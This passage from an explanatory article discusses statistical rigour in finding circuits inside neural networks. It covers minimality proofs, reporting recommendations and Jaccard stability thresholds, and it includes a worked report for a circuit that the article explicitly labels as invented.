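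One pass over the components is enough for subset-minimality if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. If the search keeps a component because the circuit fails without it, then every smaller circuit without that component also fails under a monotonic test, so later deletions cannot make the component unnecessary. The test is not monotonic in the XOR example, where v₁ alone passes but v₁ and v₂ together fail. It is also not monotonic in the earlier example of two cancelling heads, where a circuit with neither head matches the model but adding only one of them changes the output.

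Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring input and patching robustness together gives a monotonic test under two conditions. The range used for patching must include the range of inputs, and the possible activations must be closed under concatenation. The second condition means that if some components take their values from one input and the rest from another, a single input in the range must produce that same combination. Two neurons that always have equal values violate this condition whenever those values vary, because no input can give them different ones. The proof of minimality can therefore fail in networks with duplicate components, where a researcher would most want to know which components are necessary.

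Finding a cardinally minimal circuit is harder. When the test is monotonic, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full model makes it fail. Every circuit that passes must contain at least one component from each blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. Checking only small groups for blocking sets gives a lower bound on its size. In the digit network, some circuits from the one-pass search matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass. Even with groups of at most three neurons, this took thousands of verification queries per image. Checking every group of three edges in GPT-2 small would mean covering about 5.7 trillion groups.

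Even the smallest circuit need not be unique, as the OR gate example showed. The gate's only blocking set contains both heads, and choosing either one gives a cardinally minimal circuit. A researcher who had all the blocking sets could list every smallest circuit instead of reporting only the first one found.

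## What a report of a discovered circuit should state

Papers on circuit discovery usually report one circuit and how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Readers cannot tell from this how many edges are likely to be spurious, or whether other prompts would have led to a different circuit. Several recent papers recommend reporting more.

### Published recommendations

Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to rerun the search on bootstrap samples and report how much the circuits overlap and how much their error varies. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, ideally after trying others, and to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. Their third request is to vary the intervention, for example by corrupting prompts with different amounts of noise.

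*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the details of the claim as well as its stability. It recommends that researchers state the behaviour, the inputs, the kinds of explanation they allowed, the measure of error and the error that remains. If the evidence supports several circuits equally, they should report all of them. The paper also recommends uncertainty estimates, comparisons with null networks, and a statement of whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Researchers can still choose a task that favours the explanation they prefer, but readers will be able to see that they did.

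Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want researchers to develop guidelines together on a public platform. Their draft guidelines include reporting negative cases and testing on random rather than hand-picked examples. They cite a precedent from biology, the 2001 MIAME standard, which lists the minimum information that a report of a microarray experiment must contain. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

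Some studies already do part of this. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC's threshold on a control condition, using separate validation prompts, and tested each circuit on 225 unseen prompts. They also compared each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Kinger and colleagues, who tested 6,320 possible connections between 80 worm neurons, state that they used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure because it allows any dependence between tests. They explain why they set the FDR at 10% instead of the usual 5% and show how the number of connections changes at levels from 1% to 20%.

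### The proposed threshold of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. If only one circuit is correct, the errors per run still average at least 11% of the circuit's size.

Many circuits would fail. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, the mean index under bootstrap resampling was 0.56 across all models and tasks. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated ACDC on fresh prompts, even the best result fell just short. Yet the circuits from those runs were 99% to 102% as accurate on prompts from another run as on their own. The index can therefore be low even when the circuits work equally well.

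A high index also does not show that a circuit is correct. For example, ACDC with a fixed order would score a perfect 1 on the OR gate.

The index also depends on circuit size. If two circuits of k edges differ in a single edge, their index is (k − 1)/(k + 1). This is 0.71 for six edges and 0.8 for nine, so a circuit with fewer than nine edges fails a threshold of 0.8 whenever one edge changes. Very large circuits overlap substantially even by chance. Seth and colleagues report an index of 0.83 for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, but their circuits keep 371 of the model's 528 components. Two random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.54, and the lowest possible index is 0.41.

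A single cut-off is therefore hard to defend for all circuits. The index is more informative when reported with the circuit's size, the overlap expected by chance, and how often each edge appears. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure weights all edges equally, which could hide a stable core of edges.

### A complete report for an invented circuit

**The model, the circuit and all results in this example are invented.** The model has four layers, each with eight heads and one MLP. Head 1.4 means head 4 of layer 1, with layers and heads numbered from 0. The task is Greater-Than, and the score is the probability difference.

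| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 800 prompts, each with a different sentence. Corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the start year to "01". |
| Edges considered | All 1,519 |
| Target quantity | The average fall in the score when one edge of the circuit found by the search is patched, with every edge outside that circuit already patched |
| Search | ACDC on 400 prompts, from output to input, testing higher-numbered heads first. It deletes an edge if the score falls by less than 0.02. Eight edges remain. |
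| Test | The other 400 prompts. The null hypothesis for each edge is that its true effect is at most 0.02. |
| Error control | Benjamini–Yekutieli at an FDR of 10%, valid under any dependence between tests. Six edges pass. The same six pass at 5%, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% would add a seventh. |
| Smallest detectable effect | 0.034 with 80% power, if the effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 between prompts |
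| Circuit faithfulness | On the test prompts, the score is 0.55 for the six-edge circuit, 0.80 for the full model and 0.02 with every edge patched. The circuit recovers 68% of the difference. |
| Stability | Mean Jaccard index of 0.69 over 100 bootstrap reruns of the search |
| Other settings | A threshold of 0.01 gives 19 edges, including all eight. A threshold of 0.04 gives the six that passed. With random earlier years instead of "01", the search drops the edge from MLP 2 to the output. |
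| Alternative circuits | Testing lower-numbered heads first gives a circuit with head 1.6 in place of head 1.4. After the same tests it has six edges, shares four with the first circuit and scores 0.54. In the full model, patching either head alone lowers the score by 0.01, and patching both lowers it by 0.46. |
| Null networks | The whole procedure on 20 copies of the model with randomised weights. No circuit scores above 0.05, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. |

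| Edge | Average effect | 95% interval | Bootstrap reruns with this edge | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input → MLP 0 | 0.580 | 0.551 to 0.609 | 100 | Yes |
| MLP 0 → head 1.4 (value) | 0.580 | 0.551 to 0.609 | 100 | Yes |
| Head 1.4 → MLP 2 | 0.510 | 0.483 to 0.537 | 100 | Yes |
| MLP 3 → output | 0.350 | 0.326 to 0.374 | 100 | Yes |
| MLP 2 → MLP 3 | 0.310 | 0.286 to 0.334 | 100 | Yes |
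| MLP 2 → output | 0.170 | 0.150 to 0.190 | 100 | Yes |
| Head 1.4 → MLP 3 | 0.029 | 0.019 to 0.039 | 84 | No (p = 0.036) |
| Head 1.4 → output | 0.022 | 0.012 to 0.032 | 58 | No (p = 0.34) |

The first two edges have identical effects because all the information in the circuit passes through both. Their tests are therefore completely dependent, which is one reason to prefer Benjamini–Yekutieli here.

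The search does not meet the proposed threshold of 0.8, but the six edges that passed the test appeared in every rerun. The instability comes from the last two edges in the table and from eight others that each appeared in about a fifth of the reruns.

### What the numbers do and do not support

| Number | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 0.170 for MLP 2 → output | "Patching this edge in the eight-edge circuit lowers the score by about 0.17 on prompts like these." | "The full model's score would fall by 0.17 without this edge." |
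| FDR of 10% | "If we repeated the procedure many times, on average at most 10% of the edges we reported would have effects of 0.02 or less." | "Each of these six edges has a 90% chance of being real." |
| Detectable effect of 0.034 | "If one of the eight edges had an effect this large, the test would probably have confirmed it." | "No edge outside the circuit has an effect this large." |
| 100 of 100 reruns | "The search keeps this edge whichever of these prompts we resample." | "The model needs this edge." |
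| Jaccard index of 0.69 | "Two reruns typically share about four fifths of their edges." | "A fifth of the reported edges are spurious." |
| 68% of the score difference | "The circuit alone recovers about two thirds of the behaviour, as measured by this score." | "Two thirds of the model's computation for this task takes place in the circuit." |
| Two circuits with similar scores | "At least two circuits reproduce the behaviour about equally well." | "There are exactly two such circuits." |
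| p = 0.048 for null networks | "The procedure rarely finds a circuit this good in a network with random weights." | "The chance that this circuit is spurious is 4.8%." |

The detectable effect is the easiest to misread. ACDC deleted 1,511 edges before the test began, and the test does not cover them.

The edge from head 1.4 to MLP 2 shows why a report should include the alternative circuit. This edge has a large effect, a narrow interval and an inclusion frequency of 100%, yet a different search order replaces it. The experiment that patches both heads supports the conclusion that either head can carry the start year. Without that experiment, the report would have presented head 1.4 as the only route.

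### Objections to reporting this much

Requiring a full statistical report for every early idea would hinder exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point and exempts work that generates hypotheses rather than testing them. The exemption ends when a paper presents the circuit as the model's mechanism. Exploratory work can still control error. Kinger and colleagues, for example, control the FDR but cite the exploratory purpose of their analysis as a reason for a looser level.

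*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* disputes the view that better discovery methods will make the statistics unnecessary, because many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are themselves statistical remedies. A more accurate method also cannot determine which of two interchangeable heads is "the" circuit.

Lan and colleagues argue that even if a circuit is judged only by whether it helps someone steer, edit or compress a model, someone still has to define success and check that the benchmark resembles real use. The circuit should also be compared with a random selection. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned only the 30% of a Llama model's weights that a circuit method ranked highest, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41% to 70%. Fine-tuning a random 30% gave 67%. Across 16 combinations of selection method and model, circuits had no average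 advantage over random selection.

A circuit's faithfulness does not show that it is useful. When Seth and colleagues pruned the same model using ten rankings of its components, the rankings with better patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). That result comes from one model and one task, but anyone who wants to use a circuit for pruning should measure the pruned model's accuracy directly.

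The amount of extra computation depends on the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that it can be small, since researchers can reuse stored results and some null models need only one forward pass. EAP and EAP-IG allow this reuse, because a researcher can save each prompt's scores and average them again for every bootstrap sample. Parekh found that pruning one graph under nine settings added only 5.5% to the running time.

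ACDC, by contrast, requires a new search for each bootstrap sample. At about ten GPU-hours per circuit, 100 reruns would take 1,000 GPU-hours, more than Bayat Makou and colleagues spent on all 75 of their circuits. They instead ran three searches per condition. Keeping the edges found in at least two of the three searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

Testing on held-out prompts takes much less compute than rerunning the search. In the invented example, the search takes about 600,000 forward passes and the test of eight edges takes about 4,000. A researcher without enough compute for 100 reruns can still run this test and state how many reruns they did.

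### What current software computes

Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT library automates several of these checks. It measures how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour under two kinds of intervention, how much circuits overlap between samples, and whether the result holds when the prompts change. It also compares the circuit with random ones of the same size and tests it on a related task. Before a search, it can check a dataset for problems such as clean and corrupted prompts of different lengths. Seth and colleagues report that *MIB* supports two of these six checks and that the Auto-Circuit library partly supports two.

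The stability check in their experiments used three samples, so it compared three pairs of circuits, while 100 samples would give 4,950 pairs. They acknowledge this limit. Most of their other experiments used a single random seed.

The six checks do not include confidence intervals for individual edges, control of the false discovery rate, power calculations or a search for alternative circuits, so users have to add these themselves. The library's standard output stores one score per component, but calculating an interval also requires the variation between prompts, so users would need to save each component's score for each prompt.

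*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides uncertainty estimates that remain valid when researchers scan many candidates, revise their hypotheses as results arrive, and stop collecting data at any point. Completeness is harder to automate because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* suggests that statisticians could define the share of variance a circuit explains, similar to R² in regression.
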